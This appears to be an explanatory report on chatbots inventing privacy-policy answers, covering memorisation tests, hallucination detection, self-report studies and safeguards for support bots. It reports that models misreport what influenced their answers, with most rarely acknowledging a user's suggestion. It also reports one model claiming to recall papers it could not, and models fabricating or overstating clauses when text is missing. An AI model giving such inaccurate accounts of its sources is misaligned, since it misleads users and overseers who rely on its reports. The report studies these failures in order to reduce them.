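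| Famous company and a matched obscure one | Better on the famous one | Similar on both, if both pages load | Similar on both |
| Quotation checked against dated copies | A long, distinctive match with a version from before the cutoff | A match with the page in the log | No long match, or only text that many policies share |

Real results will be less clear-cut, because a model can remember one clause and invent the next. A model may also behave differently when its input indicates that it has no search tool.

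### Why 20 correct answers may show only three memories

Suppose researchers ask a model 32 questions about a well-known airline's privacy policy, with search off. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Condition | Correct out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The model has the airline's policy | 28 |
| The model has only the airline's name | 20 |
| The model answers about an invented airline, and graders mark those answers against the real airline's policy | 17 |

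A comparison with and without the document, like the one in *Mirage*, would show that the model keeps 71% of its score when it has only the name. That percentage would overstate how much of the policy the model remembers, because 17 of the answers about the invented airline are also correct, even though they contain no recalled information about the real one. The model can get that many from the questions' wording and from practices that most companies share.

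Using the real name therefore adds only three correct answers, and only that gain is evidence that the model knows something about this airline. Three is a net figure, so the researchers may not be able to tell which questions account for it. For example, the real name might have corrected eight answers and spoiled five.

The model may know more than three clauses. If it remembers that the airline keeps data "only as long as necessary", that memory adds nothing to the score, because the model gives the same answer for the invented airline. A rough correction is possible if the model is as likely to remember typical clauses as unusual ones. Typical answers fail on 15 of the 32 questions, and the real name recovers three of those 15:

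share known = (20 − 17) / (32 − 17) = 0.2

On that assumption, the model knows the answers to about six questions, roughly half of which it would have got right anyway.

The subtraction also assumes that the model is equally likely to guess about both airlines. If it declines to answer more often for the invented one, the baseline of 17 is too low, and some of the three extra correct answers may be guesses. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a best guess about both airlines and averaging over several invented names.

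With only 32 questions, the three extra correct answers could easily be chance. If the name makes no difference, each answer that changes is as likely to become right as wrong. If three answers became right and none became wrong, the probability of that happening by chance is one in eight. If eight became right and five became wrong, the probability of a result at least that favourable is 29%. A rough 95% range for the real gain is zero to six questions in the first case, and from a loss of four to a gain of ten in the second. Even if every change were an improvement, the probability would fall below 5% only with at least five changes.

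Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't make 32 questions more representative of the policy. Adding companies helps more. If the second pattern held across ten companies, 80 answers would become right and 50 wrong, and a gain that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation treats all 320 questions as independent, and questions about the same policy are not. Nicolaysen handled a similar problem by resampling whole groups of related legal figures. With 411 questions that two models both answered, the 95% range for the difference in their rates of outdated answers was still about five percentage points wide.

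### Documents written for the test

Researchers can apply the idea of a fictional company to a whole benchmark by writing documents that no model has seen. For *REPLIQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), a contractor hired people to write 17,954 documents, each about 1,000 words long, about invented people, places and events. One of the 17 topics was company policies.

Other workers wrote 89,770 questions, five for each document. They saw only an automatic summary, so they sometimes asked about things the document didn't mention. About 20% of the questions had no answer in the text, and the right reply to those was "unanswerable". The researchers released the collection in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 so that developers could not train on all of it at once.

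Monteiro and colleagues tested 18 models on the first part of their collection of questions about invented documents. They compared the results with those on TriviaQA, an older collection of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. They mainly measured recall, the share of words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer. Most models did clearly worse on the invented documents, and Command R+'s recall fell by about half. Monteiro and colleagues took this as a sign that models relied on memory, but the two collections also differ in their questions and answers.

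The stronger evidence comes from testing several models without any documents. Their recall on TriviaQA hardly fell, and GPT models improved slightly, but recall was poor on RepLiQA, whose documents are invented. A correct answer on RepLiQA was therefore usually a sign that the model had read the text, which wasn't true of TriviaQA.

Models also declined the unanswerable questions more often with the document than without it, even though the prompts told them to decline if they lacked the information. This matches the later result with missing and irrelevant financial reports. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The documents are also less useful now, because anyone has been able to download all five parts since June 2025.

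Later researchers kept using the method. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025) tested a question-answering system on RepLiQA because a company's bot should answer from that company's policies, not from other policies memorised in training. The researchers used the part released in April 2025, the newest available to them.

Even when the document is invented, a model can sometimes guess correctly because the question gives away the answer. *FictionalQA* (2025) identified such questions by having a model answer each one with and without the invented document. *RECON* (2026) used a similar filter, which flagged any question that at least two of three models answered correctly without the text and left 1,414 of 1,604 questions. This filter would remove many ordinary questions about privacy policies, including ones that users ask, so researchers may prefer to keep those questions and subtract the score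 models get without the policy.

### Repeated answers can be repeated guesses

The methods so far need control over the model's inputs. A simpler approach asks the same question many times and treats disagreement as a warning. One version, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model that has never seen Twang Strings' policy answers two questions about it, 20 times each. When the question asks for a number, the model answers "seven years" eight times, "two years" six times, "five years" four times and "six years" twice, which gives an entropy of about 1.8 bits. When the question asks for the general rule, the model answers "only as long as necessary" all 20 times, which gives an entropy of zero. The method flags only the first set of answers, although the model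 invented both.

The stock phrase passes the repeated-sampling test because the test measures how strongly the model prefers one answer. That preference can come from the company's own policy or from thousands of other policies. An outdated clause that the model remembers well would also pass.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this weakness on trivia and science questions. The researchers sampled 15 answers per question and separated errors that stayed the same every time from errors that varied. They then calculated how often a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one, where chance is 0.5. The result was 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for constant ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many constant ones, or slightly more.

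Constant errors are more common with some models and questions than with others. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3 8B in which about 12% of hallucinations were identical in all ten runs. The share would probably be higher for stock clauses.

Rewording the question catches some further errors, but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that other wrong answers recur whatever the wording. A second model may also help, at least with trivia. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a constant error. A second model would probably help less with stock clauses.

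Repeated sampling is more useful when the model is also asked about fictional companies. If it answers "27 months" 20 times for a real shop but gives varying periods for invented ones, the real name evidently affects the answer. If it gives the same stock phrase for all of them, its consistency is not evidence that the answer comes from the real shop's policy.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

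A user might simply ask, "Did you read that in the policy?" The reply is weak evidence, because models often misreport what influenced them.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models on questions that came with an answer suggested by the user, and had the models state what they had relied on. To check these statements, the researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

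When a user's suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the models acknowledged it in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5.5 acknowledged it in 55% of cases, but also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. On a measure where random reporting scores 0.50, no model scored above 0.66. These figures cover only users' suggestions, and models might report their use of documents more accurately.

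In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether four smaller open-weight models could report where their answers came from. After a model had answered a factual question, they replaced the document in its internal memory of the conversation, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from its own knowledge. Replacing the document never changed the model's report, but replacing the internal record of the question and answer with one from another run always did, even though the words were the same.

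The reports therefore depended on something left over from answering, which is more encouraging than if the models had made up an explanation afterwards. But the researchers kept only runs in which the original report was the expected one, so they didn't measure how often reports are right in general. They also couldn't tell whether the leftover signal showed that the model had used the document or only that a relevant one was available. The difference matters for a famous company's policy, which a model may both remember and have in its context.

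Asking a model whether seeing the missing policy would change its answer may not work any better. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave ten models either a film's plot summary or its poster, and asked them to name the film's genres and predict what they would answer if they received the other item. In the median case, the models changed 70.1% of their answers when they received it. The median predicted rate of change was never above 9.6% in this task or three others. The prompt had described repeating the answer as normal. Removing that hint for two models raised their predictions for films, but these still usually fell short of the actual changes.

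A model's claim to remember a document needs checking too. In a test for *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 research papers. The researchers asked it for the size of the main effect in each paper, and none of the figures it recalled was close to the published one.

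## Reducing invented policy answers

Models do not reliably report where their answers came from, so it is better to prevent an invented clause than to question the model about it afterwards. The earliest chance to do this is before the model receives the question.

### Checking that the policy is there

Ordinary software can check whether there is a policy to pass to the model, so the check doesn't depend on the model detecting that the policy is missing. The check also targets missing documents, the case that models handled worst in the tests with financial reports.

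The software needs to check a file's contents as well as its existence, since a failed fetch can leave a menu or a cookie notice instead of the policy. For Twang Strings, it could require at least 300 words, the shop's name and an effective date. The word count would catch most failed downloads, and the name would catch another company's policy, which a model might mistake for the right one. If the text fails any of these tests, the software can send a fixed reply, such as "I can't open our privacy policy at the moment", without calling the model.

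### What supplying the text does not solve

If the policy passes the check, the model should get the version in force for the user's country. In the test on German law, ChatGPT-5.1 did far better when the researchers supplied the provisions in force on the relevant date than when it searched the web.

But models also invent details about documents they have been given. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) gave 35 open-weight models sets of documents and asked some questions whose answers weren't in the documents. Software generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so Roig knew what they contained and could score the answers without a human or AI judge. Some of the unanswerable questions were about things that appeared nowhere in the documents. Others asked for a detail that a particular document left out, like asking for a retention period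 when a policy gives none.

The table shows how often five of the models fabricated an answer to these trap questions. Each figure is the model's best result across four settings of temperature, which controls how random its word choices are.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.4% | 12.4% | Not tested |
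| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of all 35 models at the shortest length, where the median was about 25%. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models that Roig tested at both lengths. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 remaining models stayed below 10%. GLM 4.5 was not among them, so the best possible rate at that length may be lower.

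The shortest input length in Roig's tests is the most relevant to a single policy, since even the longest policy in Freiberger and colleagues' speed test was not much longer. A support bot that loads the policy along with the terms of service and every help page could reach the longer lengths. Roig's longer inputs also contained more documents, so it is unclear whether the length or the number of documents caused the extra fabrications. Giving the bot one complete policy avoids both, and it keeps exceptions that a search for matching passages might miss.

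A model's skill at finding facts was a poor predictor of how often it made them up. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B got 91.5% and 90.2% of questions right when a single document contained the answer, but Llama fabricated answers to about half of the trap questions and GLM to about one in thirty. Among models that got at least 90% of the ordinary questions right, fabrication rates ranged from about 1% to 50%. A company that tested a bot only on questions its policy answers could therefore miss this difference.

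Setting the temperature to zero, as companies often do for factual work, isn't a dependable fix either. In 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware, a higher temperature produced fewer fabrications, though usually not by much.

Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, ran the tests around the end of 2025. They included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the exact rates may not apply to those companies' current products. The split between finding facts and declining to invent them is more likely to apply to them, because it also appeared in the tests with financial reports, which included OpenAI's models.

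### Telling the model to stay within the text

A policy may answer only part of a question. Suppose a customer asks, "How long do you keep my orders, do you sell my data, and can I get a copy of it?" and Twang Strings' policy covers only the first part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a pilot study of such questions, run in November 2026 with material about UK immigration, international education and software tools.

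Mohammadi wrote five questions with three parts each and six versions of the reference material for every question. Three versions covered one part, two covered two parts and one covered all three. This gave 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered parts in total. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, answered each case five times, so every run produced 150 responses and 450 parts to judge.

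Some of the material made it easy to draw a wrong conclusion. One version stated that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that their dependants have the same entitlement to treatment, but not what the surcharge pays for. The wrong conclusion is that healthcare is free for the whole family, which nothing in the material supports.

The basic prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and gave it the material. In a second run, Mohammadi added "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the model to say so if the material didn't cover part of the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 itself then judged the responses, classifying every part. It counted a claim as unsupported even if it was true or hedged, which is the right standard for privacy policies because so many guesses about them are true. Mohammadi later had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same responses.

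| Result | Haiku, basic prompt | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, basic prompt | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims on uncovered parts | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| The same, with the stronger judge | 85% | 2% | 93% | 9% |
| Unsupported claims added to covered parts | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| The same, with the stronger judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |
| Covered parts that the model withheld | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |

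The effect on uncovered parts is large enough that it doesn't depend on the judge. Both models could leave those parts unanswered, but they rarely did until told to.

The instruction seems to suppress few answers that the material supports. Haiku withheld none of these, and Llama withheld 7%. Llama's overall loss may be smaller than that, because the 7% excludes refusals on safety or policy grounds, which fell from 12% of all parts to 2%. Mohammadi's figures imply that Llama left roughly 14% of the covered parts unanswered without the instruction, counting refusals, and at most 12% with it.

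Most of the remaining errors were answers that overstated the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and "most programmes require 6.5" became "the required score is 6.5". In a privacy policy, the same error would turn "we may share your data with advertisers" into "we share your data with advertisers". This error is also the hardest to measure. When Mohammadi labelled 30 parts from the second run by hand, the labels matched the first judge's on only 20 and the stronger judge's on 22, and most of the disagreements were about added claims.

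The pilot is small, one person wrote all the cases, and neither model is among the most capable. The models had some relevant material in every case, so the result doesn't show what the instruction does when there is none. When there was none in other tests, similar instructions didn't get ChatGPT-5.1 to decline questions about German law, and they made mirages more frequent in the image tests. It is therefore still necessary to check that the model has the text, even when it is instructed to stay within it.

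Telling a model to abstain also offers little protection against the wrong text. Mohammadi cites a 2026 experiment by Setiawan in which this instruction worked well for small models when the evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. An outdated policy, or one for another country, is misleading in this way.

### Separate answers for "not stated" and "not available"

A bot should respond differently when a policy doesn't answer the question and when the bot doesn't have the policy. The pilot can't show whether models distinguish these cases, because Mohammadi accepted silence, a referral elsewhere and "I don't know" as equally good responses to missing information.

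Having the software return "not available" is safer, because it can detect whether the policy loaded. The model then only has to judge whether the text answers the question. If the model receives only selected passages, a more accurate reply is "I didn't find this in the parts of the policy I checked". That wording would have kept Freiberger and colleagues' assistant from attributing gaps in its own search to the policy. A form needs a separate value for each of these replies, because GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions once it could enter "insufficient evidence". Most open-weight models still invented them with that option.

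The wrong performance measure can undo this work. The faithfulness score in RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, is the share of a response's statements that the supplied text supports. All 20 responses that Mohammadi scored with it fell short of perfect, including five that had no unsupported claims according to the hand labels. RAGAS had counted statements such as "I don't have that information" as unsupported. A developer who tuned a bot to raise this score would be training it not to admit when it lacks information.

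### Showing the clause and its date

After the model answers, the bot can show the clause the answer relied on, along with the date of that version of the policy and a link to it. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Checking by software that the quotation appears in the supplied text would stop an invented clause such as "We keep order records for seven years". The check wouldn't establish whether a real clause supports the answer, and models often quoted inadequate evidence in the experiment with CiteVQA questions.

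Quoting the policy may be most useful against the errors that remained in Mohammadi's pilot. If the bot answers "Yes, we share your data with advertisers" above a quoted clause that contains "may", the customer can see the difference without a judge having to classify it.

The date and link should come from the software's record of the page it loaded, because a model can invent those too. They let the customer spot an old version of the policy even when the quotation is accurate. The link should lead to the full document so the customer can check for exceptions that the quotation leaves out.

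### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

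OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update two months earlier that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a question that begins "According to the policy I attached" has a false premise if the upload failed.

In one example from the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), a developer has set up a bot to check code in a format called JSON, and the user just says hello. OpenAI approves of a reply that invites the user to paste the code, but not of "I don't see any JSON to validate", which would confuse someone who can't see the developer's instructions. For a support bot, this suggests telling the customer what to do next as well as what is missing.

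These rules describe a goal that models don't yet fully meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Spec a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models don't fully reflect the October 2026 version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. In the SEE benchmark, GPT-6 Astra acknowledged missing images in only about half of its responses.

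Anthropic has a comparable set of written principles, which it calls a constitution. It also publishes much more specific system prompts, the instructions its apps give the model at the start of a conversation. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) warns, "A prompt implying a file is present doesn't mean one is," and says that Claude checks for itself.

The same prompt restricts what Claude may say about Anthropic's products. It lists some basic facts and warns that details may have changed. If a user asks about message limits, prices or anything else the list leaves out, Claude should say it doesn't know and refer the user to Anthropic's support site. Anthropic evidently doesn't want Claude to answer such questions from memory, and its reason applies equally to privacy policies. But the rule covers only Anthropic and its products, so it would not stop Claude from answering a question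 about Spotify's policy from memory.

Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the published version applies to some chats with web search turned off. Chats with search on use other versions, which Anthropic doesn't publish there. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison by elvec1o, contains a different rule for product questions, under which Claude says it needs to search and then consults Anthropic's documentation before answering. If the comparison is accurate, Anthropic has used both sensible responses to a missing document, fetching it and admitting that it isn't there.

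A published prompt shows what Anthropic asked Claude to do, but not how often Claude does it. Prompts like this could help explain why consumer apps did better than APIs in the *Mirage* tests, since Anthropic's updates to these prompts don't apply to its API. Nobody has tested that explanation by comparing answers with and without the line about files. A company that builds a support bot through the API has to write its own version of that line.

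### A procedure for users

1. Open the policy on the company's website, check its date and the country it covers, and paste the whole text into the chat. This avoids failed fetches and old versions.
2. Ask the chatbot to quote the last sentence of the policy, and compare it with the page. A mismatch suggests that part of the text is missing, and models don't reliably report missing input themselves.
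3. Tell the chatbot to answer only from the pasted text and to say which parts of the question the text doesn't cover. A similar instruction almost eliminated unsupported claims about uncovered parts in Mohammadi's pilot.
4. Ask for the exact clause, find it on the page and look for words such as "may" and "most" that the answer has dropped. Read any section on exceptions too.
5. If the chatbot replies that the policy doesn't say, search the page for a few likely words. Freiberger and colleagues' assistant sometimes gave such a reply when the answer was there.

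A user who can't find the policy should treat any specific period, name or address from the chatbot as a guess, however confident the answer sounds.

### A procedure for a company with a support bot

1. Have software check the policy's length, company name and date before each answer, and send a fixed "not available" message if it fails. Models often answer when a document is missing, and an instruction to stay within the text may not stop them.
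2. Supply the complete current policy for the customer's country, without unrelated documents. Most of the models in Roig's study fabricated more when the input was longer, and the German law test showed how much the right version matters.
3. Tell the model to answer only from the policy, to name any part of the question that the policy leaves open, and to keep qualifications such as "may". Mohammadi's pilot supports the first two instructions. The third is a reasonable response to the errors that remained, but the pilot didn't test it.
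4. Provide separate replies for "not stated" and "not available" in both chats and forms. GPT-5.5's results with forms show what can happen without such an option.
5. Show the clause with its date and a link, and hold back any answer whose quotation doesn't match the policy. The link won't excuse a wrong answer, as the Air Canada case showed.
6. Before launch, and again after every change of model, test the bot with the policy missing, with another company's policy and with questions that the policy answers only in part. Count invented answers and needlessly withheld ones separately, and check a sample by hand, because Mohammadi's two judges disagreed about whether Haiku was any better than Llama without the instruction.
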